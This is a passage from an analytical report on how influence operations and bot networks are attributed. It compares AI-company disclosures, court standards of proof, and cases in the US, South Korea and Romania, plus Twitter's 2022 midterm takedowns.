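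In this case, the outside investigators had identified the person before OpenAI described the activity, so each supplied something the other lacked. However, All Eyes on Wagner does not explain how it obtained the invoices. The accounts' recorded tasks were ordinary office work, so the logs alone would have given OpenAI little reason to suspect them. The investigation did not establish any connection to Dark Clark.

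AI companies can also compare findings with one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had closed the year before. Such a link helps when each company has its own logs, but if one company only accepts the other's conclusion, it is another inherited attribution. In a 2026 report on operations from China, OpenAI described an account from one campaign posting images that accounts from another had shared earlier, but did not consider this enough to link the two campaigns.

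Operators can avoid this scrutiny by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. No AI company then holds any logs, so the operation will not appear in reports like these.

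## What courts require

Outsiders cannot read the chat logs behind OpenAI's reports or question the analysts who chose the quotations. In a lawsuit, opposing lawyers often can, because a judge can order a company to produce records and its staff to testify. Few influence operation cases have completed this process. Journalists and officials more often cite documents from its early stages, such as indictments and warrants, and sometimes treat them as verdicts.

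### Standards of proof

Courts demand more certainty as the consequences of a decision grow. These are the main American standards:

| Standard | Question | Who hears the evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Is there a fair probability that somebody committed a crime, or that a search will find evidence of one? | A judge or grand jury, from the government alone | Search, seizure, arrest, indictment |
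| Balance of probabilities (in the US, "preponderance of the evidence") | Is the claim more likely true than false? | A judge or jury, from both sides | Damages and most other civil remedies |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Is the claim highly probable? | A judge or jury, from both sides | Some civil remedies, such as punitive damages in California |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Does any reasonable doubt about guilt remain? | A judge or jury, from both sides | Criminal conviction |

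Proof on the balance of probabilities means that a claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Courts set no official figures for the other standards, though lawyers often put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more. If the evidence made it 70% likely that a firm had committed fraud with a network of fake accounts, a judge could order a search of its offices and a plaintiff should win a civil case against it, but a jury should not convict its owner.

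Whether anyone has answered the accusation also matters. To get a warrant, an investigator swears an affidavit (a written statement of the evidence), and a judge decides without hearing from the people it accuses. A federal indictment comes from a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must find probable cause, and the defence takes no part. A civil complaint requires even less evidence, because a plaintiff can file one before obtaining most of it. Courts outside the criminal system sometimes act on one side's account too. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after officials released intelligence about an online campaign, though no one had stood trial for running it.

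A verdict establishes only what the law in question requires. A prosecutor who charges someone with identity theft has to prove that the identities belonged to real people, but not that anyone believed the posts. Of the five claims in a bot-army accusation, criminal courts least often need to decide the one about effect.

A plaintiff can also win a civil case when the claim as a whole is less than 50% likely to be true. Suppose the evidence makes it 75% likely that certain accounts were fake and 65% likely that the defendant ran them. If the two points are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 49%. Juries usually decide each point separately, so this plaintiff would win.

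### What a trial adds

A court can compel people to hand over records that outside investigators usually can't get, including bank transfers, phone records and messages between a client and a contractor. Once a lawsuit is likely, the parties also have a duty to keep relevant material, and a judge can penalise them for destroying it. Witnesses testify under oath, so lying can be a crime, and the other side can question them. An FBI agent who applies for a warrant also swears to an affidavit, but nobody cross-examines the agent before the judge signs the warrant.

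Admissibility rules exclude some evidence. A party usually has to show that a document is what it appears to be, and often has to produce the person who wrote it. A leaked file of unknown origin may fail this test even if it is genuine. Judges in American federal courts also screen expert methods. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, they can consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether it has passed peer review and whether specialists accept it.

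Much of the evidence in public arguments about bots would be hard to defend in court. An expert who told a jury that a quarter of the replies to a politician were inauthentic would have to explain how the software produced that figure and how often it flagged real people. The other side could cite Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who found that 41% of the accounts above a commonly used bot-score threshold were human.

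An opposing party can also defeat evidence of coordination in court. In 2023 a New York jury convicted Douglass Mackey of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. He had posted images that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message, and other users had discussed similar images in private groups he belonged to. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he saw those discussions or joined an agreement. Researchers who score posts by similarity would have treated the similar images as some evidence of coordination, but people can copy a meme without making the agreement that conspiracy requires.

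### The Internet Research Agency

On 16 February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russians and three Russian companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign in the United States. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, charged them all with conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that enforce its rules on foreign election spending, foreign agents and visas. Some also faced charges of fraud or identity theft.

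Mueller's team alleged that the agency's staff had posed as Americans, bought political adverts, organised rallies and opened payment accounts with the stolen identities of real people. It also alleged that two companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering, had funded the work, and that the monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016. The prosecutors did not allege that the campaign had changed the election result, as Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein noted when he announced the charges.

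A second case, against the operation's alleged accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, added financial detail. The Justice Department published an FBI agent's affidavit supporting the complaint and arrest warrant. According to the affidavit, the operation's proposed budget from January 2016 to June 2018 was more than $35 million. That sum also covered audiences in Russia and other countries, so it does not measure what the agency spent on Americans. The complaint needed only probable cause, and Khusyaynova has never stood trial.

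Concord Management was the only defendant to appear in court, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Judge Sides With Gov't In Dispute With Russian Company Over Mueller Discovery*. A company can appear through its lawyers without anyone risking prison, and a defendant has a right to see much of the prosecution's evidence. The two sides argued for months over how much of it Concord's lawyers could show to people in Russia, including Prigozhin, who was also a defendant. In January 2019 prosecutors said that somebody had posted altered copies of case files online, along with a claim to have hacked Mueller's office.

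Concord also argued that the charge described no crime, but Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to dismiss it (Fogel, 2018, *Document*). In this kind of ruling, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to an offence, so the ruling is not evidence that they were true.

Friedrich's best-known ruling concerned who sponsored the activity. The indictment mentioned the Concord companies' Russian government contracts but otherwise described private conduct. Mueller's report, published in April 2019, and Attorney General William Barr's remarks about it went further. Concord complained that both wrongly tied the accused to the Russian state and passed judgment on their guilt. On 1 July 2019 Friedrich ruled that the government had broken a local court rule by releasing information not in the indictment, according to *Government Violated D.C. Local Rule in Concord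 Management Case, Court Finds* (Kannan, 2019). She accepted that the report's statements could prejudice a jury, Courthouse News reported. She imposed no sanctions and held nobody in contempt, but ordered both sides to limit their public statements, according to the Associated Press (2019).

In *Sealed Order* (2019), Friedrich ruled that the government should not tell potential jurors about a link to the Russian state that it had not charged. She did not find that the link was false, although one website that hosts a copy labels it an order telling Mueller to stop lying about Russian interference. The indictment does not prove that the Kremlin ran the agency either, because it did not charge that link.

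The Justice Department dropped the charges against both Concord companies on 16 March 2020, weeks before the trial date, so no jury considered the evidence. Prosecutors said that Concord was using the case to learn how the United States detects foreign interference while failing to comply with subpoenas. They also said that a decision about classified material had reduced the evidence they could use, and that a conviction would do little to punish a company with no presence in the country. The charges against the agency and the 13 individuals remained.

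No verdict therefore supports the claim that Prigozhin ran the agency, although the evidence for it is strong. In February 2023 he said that he had created the agency and managed it for a long time. He liked publicity and may have exaggerated his role, but his statement agrees with what Facebook, journalists and prosecutors had found, and it could have been used against him on the charges he still faced.

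### The bot farm of July 2024

On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X. It said Russians had used them for an AI-assisted bot farm, meaning software that creates and runs fake personas. X suspended the accounts that were still active.

Whoever controls a domain can create any number of email addresses on it and use each one to register an account. According to the Justice Department, the operators obtained mlrtr.com and otanmail.com from an American provider, ran private email servers on them and registered their personas with those addresses. This is much better evidence of common control than a shared IP address, since strangers normally can't create addresses on somebody else's private domain. The main exception would be a domain whose owner offers disposable addresses to the public. CyberScoop reported that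 the warrants, issued on 27 June, ordered the registrar Namecheap to redirect both domains to FBI-controlled servers.

The affidavits also describe who was behind the software, in three stages:

- In early 2022 a deputy editor-in-chief at RT led its development, because RT's managers wanted ways to distribute information beyond television.
- From April 2022 a second person and others bought the infrastructure while hiding that they were in Russia.
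- In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" whose members included RT employees. The Kremlin approved and helped to pay for it.

An FBI agent wrote that the organisation's "true purpose" was to advance the mission of the FSB and the Russian government, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *DOJ Shutters Massive Russian Bot Farm Spreading Disinformation* (2024). If this is right, the operation belongs near the top of Healey's scale of state responsibility.

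The announcement went somewhat beyond the evidence it described. Its subheading stated that RT developed the bot farm and the FSB operated it, but the summary of the affidavits said only that the FSB officer, the RT editor and other members of the organisation had access to it. An FSB officer's access is consistent with FSB control, but also with RT employees doing most of the posting. The release also stated as fact that the FSB's use of the domains broke US sanctions law, though no court had decided this.

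The judges who signed the warrants needed only to find probable cause that the domains and accounts were connected to a crime. They did not have to be sure who in Moscow had approved the project. The release named no defendant, referring only to "Individual A", "Individual B" and "FSB Officer 1", and no trial has tested its claims. At a trial, the defence could also have asked how the investigation started. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, the FBI traced the 968 accounts after help from an unnamed US government source.

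Canadian and Dutch agencies joined an advisory that attributed the software to "affiliates of RT". Their agreement strengthens the attribution if they had their own evidence, but much less if they relied on the FBI's. The Doppelganger affidavit, published two months later, had the same legal standing, but outsiders could then compare it with material leaked from the operator. Nobody has published a similar leak about the bot farm.

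### South Korea's intelligence service

South Korea pursued a case against a state operation to a final verdict. Won Sei-hoon directed the National Intelligence Service from 2009 to 2013. In June 2013, prosecutors charged him with ordering agents to post messages before the December 2012 presidential election that praised the ruling party and its candidate, Park Geun-hye, and attacked her main rival, Moon Jae-in.

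The affair began eight days before the vote, when opposition politicians surrounded the flat of an agent they suspected of posting comments. Police announced before polling day that they had found no such comments on her computers. The announcement reassured some voters but was wrong about the wider operation.

Won faced charges under two laws, one barring intelligence officials from politics and the other barring public officials from using their position to campaign in an election. Prosecutors had to show that the intelligence service ran the accounts, and the courts disagreed about how many accounts prosecutors had linked to it.

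| Court | Date | Twitter accounts accepted | Verdict on the election charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Central District Court | September 2014 | 175 | Not guilty | Two and a half years, suspended |
| Seoul High Court | February 2015 | 716 | Guilty | Three years |
| Supreme Court | July 2015 | Sent back for a new count | Sent back | New trial |
| Seoul High Court | August 2017 | 391 | Guilty | Four years |
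| Supreme Court | April 2018 | 391 upheld | Guilty | Four years upheld |

The largest increase in accounts accepted as evidence came from two text files of account names and work notes that investigators found in an agent's email. The district court refused to admit the files, but the High Court admitted them as routine work records and so accepted hundreds more accounts. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the files and the accounts that depended on them were inadmissible, according to *South Korea's top court orders new trial for ex-spy chief*, an Associated Press report published by Fox News.

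The Supreme Court excluded the files on procedural grounds. Korean law then generally required an author to confirm in court that he had written a file, and the agent did not do so. The court also found that the files were not regular enough to count as ordinary business records, because they mixed work with personal notes and material of unclear origin. It did not find that genuine citizens had run the excluded accounts, and it did not acquit Won. In 2016 South Korea's parliament changed the law so that forensic evidence can establish who wrote a digital file when the alleged author denies it.

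The retrial court convicted Won without the files. Records of what he told senior staff at the service's meetings helped establish that he had directed the work. Outside investigators almost never have such evidence of an order from the top.

The numbers in the table therefore count the accounts that each court thought prosecutors had proved with admissible evidence, and don't estimate the size of the campaign. The service's own inquiry reported in August 2017 that it had also organised up to 30 teams of civilians, about 3,500 people, but the retrial court ruled that month without reopening the case to consider this. The 1,008 accounts that Keller and colleagues used to study the campaign outnumber those in any judgment, so their list must include some that no court accepted as proved.

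No court had to decide whether the messages won Park the election. Won was serving a seven-year sentence in May 2021, but Kim's *Won Se-hoon "Unfair Supreme Court Ruling, I Want to Be Judged Again"* concerns a prosecution separate from the one over the messages, with charges that included causing losses to the national treasury.

Prosecuting a state's own officials also depends on who controls the prosecutors. In October 2013, under President Park, Yoon Suk-yeol was removed as head of the investigation after his team arrested intelligence agents without his superiors' approval. Four years later, President Moon appointed him to run the country's largest prosecutors' office. The courts had already convicted Won twice while Park was in power, so the political pressure does not make the verdict unsafe. But it gives reason to expect that similar cases elsewhere never reach a judge.

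### The Druking logs

A second South Korean case depended on records that software had kept automatically. In January 2018, comments critical of Moon's government rose suspiciously fast on Naver, the country's main news portal. Moon's Democratic Party complained to the police, but the people they arrested included members of the party. Their leader was Kim Dong-won, a blogger known as Druking, who had supported Moon before falling out with his circle over an appointment.

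Anyone who had asked only who benefited would have suspected the conservative opposition. The group used a program called KingCrab to click "like" or "dislike" on other people's comments so that chosen ones rose to the top. Many of the accounts the program ran belonged to members of the group, unlike those in a typical bot army.

The main dispute was over who sponsored the scheme. A special prosecutor accused Kim Kyoung-soo, a close ally of Moon and by then a provincial governor, of approving it. Kim admitted visiting the group's office on the evening of 9 November 2016 but denied seeing the program. The logs showed that a prototype ran for about 16 minutes that evening, starting just after eight o'clock, and the prosecution said Kim was there at the time.

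Such logs have an advantage over the progress reports in the Doppelganger leak, because nobody writes them to impress a client. But they could not show who was looking at the screen. The prosecution needed witnesses for that, and Druking's associates had reasons to shift blame. The defence used location records and the timing of a meal to argue that the visit had left no time for a demonstration, but the courts rejected this. In July 2021, the Supreme Court upheld Kim Kyoung-soo's two-year sentence for obstructing Naver's business and left in place his acquittal on an election charge.

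The offence was the deception of Naver, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the comments had changed anybody's mind.

### What a civil lawsuit can uncover

Private parties can compel evidence too. In December 2024 the actor Blake Lively sued Justin Baldoni, her co-star and director in the film *It Ends With Us*, his company Wayfarer Studios and several publicists. She alleged that they had run a smear campaign after she complained of sexual harassment on set. *Lively v. Wayfarer 2nd Am. Compl* (2026), a copy of her complaint, alleges that Wayfarer hired the publicist Melissa Nathan, her firm The Agency Group, and Jed Wallace and his firm Street Relations to carry out a "Retaliation Campaign". The Agency Group maintained that it had used standard crisis communications, according to IBTimes UK's *PR Firm Accused of Smear Campaign Against Blake Lively's Career Faces Trial*.

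Discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath, produced the publicists' messages. In one email that Marie Claire Australia quoted, the writer said the fee for social media work had risen to $30,000 a month because of an "uptick in social chatter". The social media team was also worried that Lively might mobilise Taylor Swift's fans. In another exchange, which TheWrap reported in *Blake Lively-Justin Baldoni Case Headed to Trial Without Sexual Harassment Claims*, publicists suggested they could "bury anyone".

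The messages identify a client, contractors and a price, but no fake account, whereas most investigations of influence operations start with suspicious accounts and never find the client. A monthly fee could pay for a network of false personas, or for people to monitor what users were saying, report abusive posts and pitch stories to friendly creators. Wallace denied the smear campaign and the use of fake accounts, and sued Lively for defamation in Texas, according to Hola's *It Never Ends*. By January 2026 he was no longer a defendant in her New York case, so a jury there might have heard a great deal about his work without having to decide his liability.

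An outside analysis had the opposite problem, since it identified suspicious accounts but no client behind them. Zhouhan Chen, founder of the company Information Tracer, reviewed 500 leading posts about the lawsuit and said that more than 80% of the pro-Baldoni ones showed signs of inorganic activity, according to The Express Tribune's *Data analyst examining Johnny Depp's bot campaign claims 80% of pro-Baldoni tweets*. The signs were new accounts, repetitive posting and an interest in only one topic, all of which a fan who joins X to follow a celebrity trial would also show. Because the posts were about the lawsuit, they came after the campaign that Lively alleged and were weak evidence about it, even if many of the accounts were fake.

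Lively's lawyers tried to connect the two by subpoenaing X and YouTube for information about dozens of content creators, reportedly more than 100, according to *Hot subpoena summer*. Some requests sought to identify the people behind X accounts with fewer than 100 followers. A subpoena is a sensible way to find out whether a client paid a critic, but it could also unmask people who merely dislike an actor, and people with small accounts can seldom afford a lawyer. The blogger Perez Hilton represented himself and argued that his reporting was legally protected from discovery.

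The public saw much of the evidence before anyone had tested it. Judge Liman (2026) explained why in an *Opinion and Order* of 20 January. Documents that parties file with a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide claims without a trial, carry a strong presumption of public access. A judge must unseal them, even if they would later prove inadmissible, unless there is a compelling reason for secrecy, such as protecting private information. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "unsealed" in a headline whether a jury would have seen the document. The same order dealt with motions for sanctions over evidence that parties had allegedly failed to preserve, so the surviving messages may not be the whole record.

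On 2 April Liman dismissed ten of Lively's 13 claims, including harassment, defamation and civil conspiracy, and left retaliation, aiding and abetting retaliation, and breach of contract for trial. According to Courthouse News' *Judge tosses Blake Lively's sexual harassment, defamation claims against Justin Baldoni*, he found that federal harassment law did not cover her because she was an independent contractor, that the alleged conduct on set took place outside California, and that the law protected statements by Baldoni's lawyer that repeated his arguments in court. None of these reasons concerns whether anyone manipulated social media.

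The ruling made no finding against Baldoni on the surviving claims either, and it left the main factual dispute open. At this stage a judge asks what a jury might conclude from the evidence, as JD Supra's *Lights, Camera… Liability* explains. Liman said a jury might find a plan to destroy Lively's career, according to Michigan Public's *Blake Lively's sexual harassment claims against Justin Baldoni tossed out* (2026), and that the publicity campaign "at least arguably crossed the line", 105.7 KOKZ reported. Lively's lawyer said the ruling cleared the way to trial, while Baldoni's said it confirmed what his team had always believed.

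At trial, Lively would have had to address the campaign's effect on her, because damages depend on harm. She argued that the campaign had generated more than 176 million negative impressions. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so the figure includes people who scrolled past. It also does not separate the campaign's posts from criticism that would have appeared anyway. The judge held a hearing on whether experts could testify about the surge in negative sentiment (discussed in the Allegedly Golden podcast episode *Can Expert Witnesses Prove A Smear Campaign?*). To show causation, an expert would have needed to estimate what the public would have said without the publicists, for example from similar celebrity disputes with no alleged campaign.

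The case never reached a jury because the parties filed a settlement on 7 May 2026, 11 days before the trial date, according to Bryant (2026), in *'It's Finally Over'*. Baldoni's lawyer later published the settlement. The only question left for the judge was whether Lively could recover the costs of defending against the defamation suit that Baldoni's side had filed in January 2025 and lost. A California law lets people who successfully defend such suits recover their costs if they spoke without malice about harassment and had a reasonable basis for a complaint.

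Judge Liman's second ruling, the *Opinion and Order* (2026) of 12 June, granted Lively's request in part, allowing her to recover legal fees but not punitive damages (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Blake Lively Entitled to Attorney Fees (But Not Punitive Damages)*, 2026). In August he awarded her $400,000 of the $8 million she had sought (Loving, *Blake Lively Awarded $400,000 From Justin Baldoni in Legal Battle's Finishing Move*, 2026). A person can have a reasonable basis for a complaint that a jury would later reject, so the award does not establish that the smear campaign took place. After 17 months of litigation, the public knows much more about who hired whom and for how much, but there is still no finding on whether anyone used fake accounts.

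### Why few operations reach a verdict

Most operators of foreign campaigns are out of prosecutors' reach. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and a government that ordered an operation is unlikely to prosecute the people who ran it. An indictment can still restrict where defendants travel, but it will probably never lead to a trial.

Another obstacle is that running a false persona is not in itself a crime in most democracies. Prosecutors have to find an offence that the operators committed along the way, such as identity theft, money laundering, breaching sanctions or obstructing a company's business. An operation that paid its bills legally and stole nobody's identity may break only a platform's rules. The platform can remove it within hours, which also leaves much less reason to sue.

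Even when a government has a defendant and an offence to charge, it may drop the case rather than reveal how it gathered the evidence, as in the Concord prosecution. Private parties often settle. Cases that continue take a long time, and in Won's case nearly five years passed between indictment and final conviction.

The operations that reach a verdict are therefore unusual. Won and Druking lived in the country whose courts tried them, and investigators there could seize computers and question colleagues. A list of operations proved in court would make South Korea's problem look worse than that of countries Russia regularly targets.

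This is why the lack of a verdict carries so little weight. Suppose that an accusation is 50% likely to be true on the other evidence, that courts reach a verdict on 2% of real operations and that they never convict anybody over an imaginary one. Learning that there has been no verdict lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.5%

If courts reached a verdict on 80% of real operations, the lack of a verdict would lower the probability that the accusation is true to about 17%. The 2% rate is an illustration, but with so many obstacles the true rate is probably low, at least for foreign operations. The accuser still needs evidence for each claim, because the lack of a verdict does not support the accusation.

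An acquittal after a full trial deserves more weight, because a court has heard both sides, but it means only that the prosecution did not meet a high standard with the evidence the judge allowed. In September 2014 a court cleared Won of interfering in the election. Less than five months later, the High Court convicted him of it.

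## Operations on which investigators disagree

The South Korean courts that disagreed about Won Sei-hoon were hearing one case under the same laws. Intelligence agencies, platforms, regulators and researchers investigating the same operation, by contrast, usually have different evidence and often try to answer different questions, so their conclusions can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. This happened with a TikTok campaign in Romania, six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections, and a bot farm that X announced in August 2026.

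### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who ran as an independent and declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified the notes that two intelligence services and the interior ministry had prepared for a security council meeting on 28 November. The agencies put the cost of Georgescu's TikTok campaign at €1 million and reported activity by a state cyber actor, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024).

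They described four kinds of support:

- About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active two weeks before the vote, RFE/RL reported.
- Another 797 accounts, created in 2016, had recently become active again, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*.
- A Telegram group of 1,088 people coordinated activity for the campaign.
- A TikTok user called "bogpr" had paid about $381,000 to other users, a trail that Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024), in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*, followed.

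This is reasonable evidence that the accounts were coordinated but weaker evidence that they were fake. A candidate's real supporters also post more in the last two weeks of a campaign, so the timing means little without a comparison to accounts that backed his rivals. VSquare, an investigative journalism site, describes a mix of fake accounts, real activists who organised on Telegram and Discord, and paid influencers. Only the fake accounts fit the usual idea of a bot army.

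*Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article in Brussels Signal, argues that the notes contain almost no evidence. It correctly points out that Telegram groups are standard in political campaigns, and it adds that the 797 accounts dated from before TikTok existed under that name. Accounts can be that old because TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018 and kept its users' accounts. Hundreds of old accounts becoming active together are also more suspicious than new ones, because operators buy old accounts to look established.

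The article's objection about Russia, that the documents do not suggest any foreign funding, is stronger. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found spikes in engagement on Telegram and TikTok before Georgescu's rise, but noted that the agencies "did not provide concrete evidence". BROD, a Romanian-Bulgarian observatory, was more convinced in *Undermining democracy* (2024), citing Russian-linked infrastructure that supported the content in 19 countries. Most of the case for a Russian sponsor rested on resemblance to earlier Kremlin operations. The agencies also reported 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, probably with a foreign state's support. Even if Russia carried them out, that would not show who paid for the TikTok posts.

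### Who paid for the influencers

The interior ministry had likened one of the paid campaigns to one that Russia ran in Ukraine, but the argument from resemblance soon came into doubt. The campaign used the hashtag #EchilibrusiVerticalitate, roughly "balance and uprightness". Influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and other users filled the comments with Georgescu's name.

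In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, whose candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, was running against Georgescu. The party said that someone had changed the campaign it ordered. A prosecutors' file supports this version. According to Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, a campaign meant for Ciucă was diverted to help Georgescu.

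A tax authority can follow invoices and bank transfers, which are better evidence of a sponsor than similar posting styles. But its finding covers only one campaign. It does not identify who ran the accounts in the comments and has no bearing on the money from "bogpr".

Prosecutors say "bogpr" is Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman. Police arrested him in March 2025 on 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, VSquare reported. On 9 October 2026 prosecutors sent him to trial over 874 alleged acts, according to Digi24's *Bogdan Peşchir, finanţatorul campaniei lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok* (2026). They say he sent money to influencers and ordinary TikTok users, some of it during live broadcasts, to get people to vote for Georgescu.

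Messages from the file link Peșchir to the campaign. Pricop (2026) writes in *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* that Peșchir approached a volunteer collecting signatures for Georgescu and offered help. Mediafax's *Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) quotes him as having "a few ideas and a lot of money" and reports that word of his involvement reached Georgescu and his campaign coordinator. Pricop also quotes a message to Peșchir from Georgescu's account: "I'm deleting the conversation. I advise you to do the same."

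If the messages are genuine, Georgescu's campaign knew about its unofficial financier, Peșchir, although someone on Georgescu's staff may have typed the last message. No court has ruled on the voter bribery charge yet. Voter bribery requires real voters, so a conviction would establish who paid, but not that any account was fake. The charge also does not require Peșchir to have had a foreign client.

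### What the court, TikTok and the EU decided

Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Four days later, with Romanians abroad already voting in the run-off, it unanimously annulled the election. The decision rested partly on the intelligence findings, according to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The court ruled on electoral-law grounds, finding that hidden digital methods and undeclared money had put the other candidates at a disadvantage. Those grounds would apply wherever the money came from, so the ruling is not a finding that Russia ran the campaign.

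In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a report on when courts may cancel elections. It advised courts to set out the violations and the evidence precisely, and not to rely on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot verify it. The commission did not judge the facts of the Romanian case. Its advice still applies to the notes Iohannis declassified, because they gave the agencies' conclusions without the account data behind them.

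TikTok had that data but published only totals. One of its officials reportedly told the European Parliament on 3 December that it had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round, and networks of hundreds of thousands of accounts in the days after it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Likely Kremlin-Backed Election Interference Against Romania* (2024) cites these figures. The totals confirm that fake accounts and followers were common, but without a breakdown by candidate they neither support nor contradict the agencies' figure of 25,000. TikTok denied treating Georgescu's account differently from other candidates' accounts.

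On 17 December the European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under the Digital Services Act. It relied on the declassified reports and on third parties, according to ANSA's *EU probes TikTok over Romanian presidential elections* (2024), so opening the case does not independently confirm what the agencies said. The Commission is examining whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election. A fine could reach 6% of the company's worldwide turnover but would not establish who ran the accounts. Costache (2026) reports in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024* that the Commission was still asking TikTok for information in October 2026.

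Romanian prosecutors have gone further in public statements than in their charges. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, called Georgescu "the beneficiary of Russia's hybrid war actions", according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. A person can benefit from an operation without ordering it or knowing about it. The charges Florența was announcing concerned an alleged plot to turn protests violent after the annulment, so a guilty verdict would not settle who was behind the TikTok accounts. The trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others began a year later, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). Georgescu denies involvement.

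| Body | Its evidence | Which of the five claims it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies and interior ministry | Account activity, Telegram group, payments | Coordination, and fakeness for some accounts; Russian sponsorship only by resemblance |
| Constitutional Court | The agencies' notes | None independently; it ruled on the fairness of the election |
| Tax authority | Payment records | Sponsor of one influencer campaign |
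| TikTok | Internal account data | Fakeness, in totals that do not separate the candidates |
| Prosecutors | Messages and payments | An alleged sponsor, whose trial is pending |
| European Commission | The agencies' notes and TikTok's answers | None so far |

The table does not include the claim that manipulation caused Georgescu's rise. RFE/RL made this claim, reporting that he had risen from 1% shortly before the race to 22%. But polls can miss a candidate's supporters, and some people who saw his videos presumably liked what he said.

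In the official results, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, who came third and missed the run-off. If the campaign's extra votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have needed to produce about one in six of Georgescu's votes to put him in the run-off. Only about 2,700 votes separated Ciolacu from Elena Lasconi in second place, so a far smaller effect could have decided whom Georgescu would face.

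### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave approved researchers the posts from six midterm networks it had removed, so they had better data on these networks. Analysts at the Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab, working for the Election Integrity Partnership, described the networks within a week.

| Twitter's name | Accounts | Tweets | Technical signs | Main content |
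|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENA1 | 37 | 109,410 | Iran | Anti-Trump personas; links to a site called EvenPolitics |
| MENA2 | 16 | 24,579 | Iran and Israel | Anti-Trump personas; a separate group that promoted anti-Israel hackers |
| MENA3 | 5 | 5,832 | Iran | A fake progressive group and a pro-Trump account |
| APAC1 | 3 | 396 | China | Attacks on Senator Marco Rubio of Florida |
| APAC2 | 22 | 255,604 | China | Mostly pro-Trump personas |
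| APAC3 | 1,872 | 310,043 | Hong Kong and Singapore | Mostly praise of China |

The evidence that the accounts were fake is good. The three "Floridians" in APAC1 used profile pictures that also appeared on Ukrainian dating sites and in a blog post about dental braces. One told organisers of an abortion-rights rally that it wanted to come, then said it had a business trip and asked how to help online.

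It is much less certain who sponsored the activity. Twitter told researchers that it was not attributing the activity to any specific government, according to a news report that Prasashan reposted. The Election Integrity Partnership noted that its analysts could not see Twitter's technical indicators, that a sophisticated operator can manipulate them, and that location "is not concrete evidence of state actor involvement". The security company Mandiant had judged, with low confidence, that MENA1 served Iranian political interests.

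Some of the content is also hard to reconcile with a state sponsor. EvenPolitics carried articles supporting the women's protests in Iran, though it had copied them from The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times, and Iranian operators may not have read them closely. Accounts in APAC2 retweeted an American author of books on leadership 12,396 times, and it is hard to see how this served Chinese foreign policy. A contractor with several clients could have produced this mixture, as could an operator who wanted the accounts to look ordinary.

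US intelligence agencies later reached firmer conclusions about China and Iran. The Washington Times (2023) quoted their assessment that China's effort had included using inauthentic accounts to covertly denigrate a US senator, and that Iranian hackers had posed as left-leaning Americans. This matches the general pattern of Twitter's networks, and the China finding could well describe APAC1, but the quoted passages do not name any of the six networks. Twitter and the agencies are also not fully independent sources, because Twitter began looking at MENA2 after a tip from government partners.

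### Effort and effect

The six networks posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. The number of tweets measures the operators' effort, and likes are a rough measure of whether anybody responded. A headline about 700,000 tweets from networks tied to China and Iran would be accurate but misleading.

The 84% is also hard to interpret because many of these accounts' posts were retweets, and Twitter credits likes on a retweet to the original post. Many of the 592,333 would therefore have shown no likes even if people had seen them.

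An average also hides which accounts got the response. The 16 accounts of MENA2 produced only 3% of the tweets but received about 1.36 million likes, roughly 55 per tweet, while APAC2 received fewer than 2 per tweet. One MENA2 persona, "Alicia Smith", had over 24,000 followers, and her most popular tweet, about President Zelenskyy refusing to leave Ukraine, got 29,120 likes. The likes were probably mostly genuine, but most of those users already held the opinion they were liking, so the likes are evidence that the persona had found an audience but not that it had changed anyone's mind.

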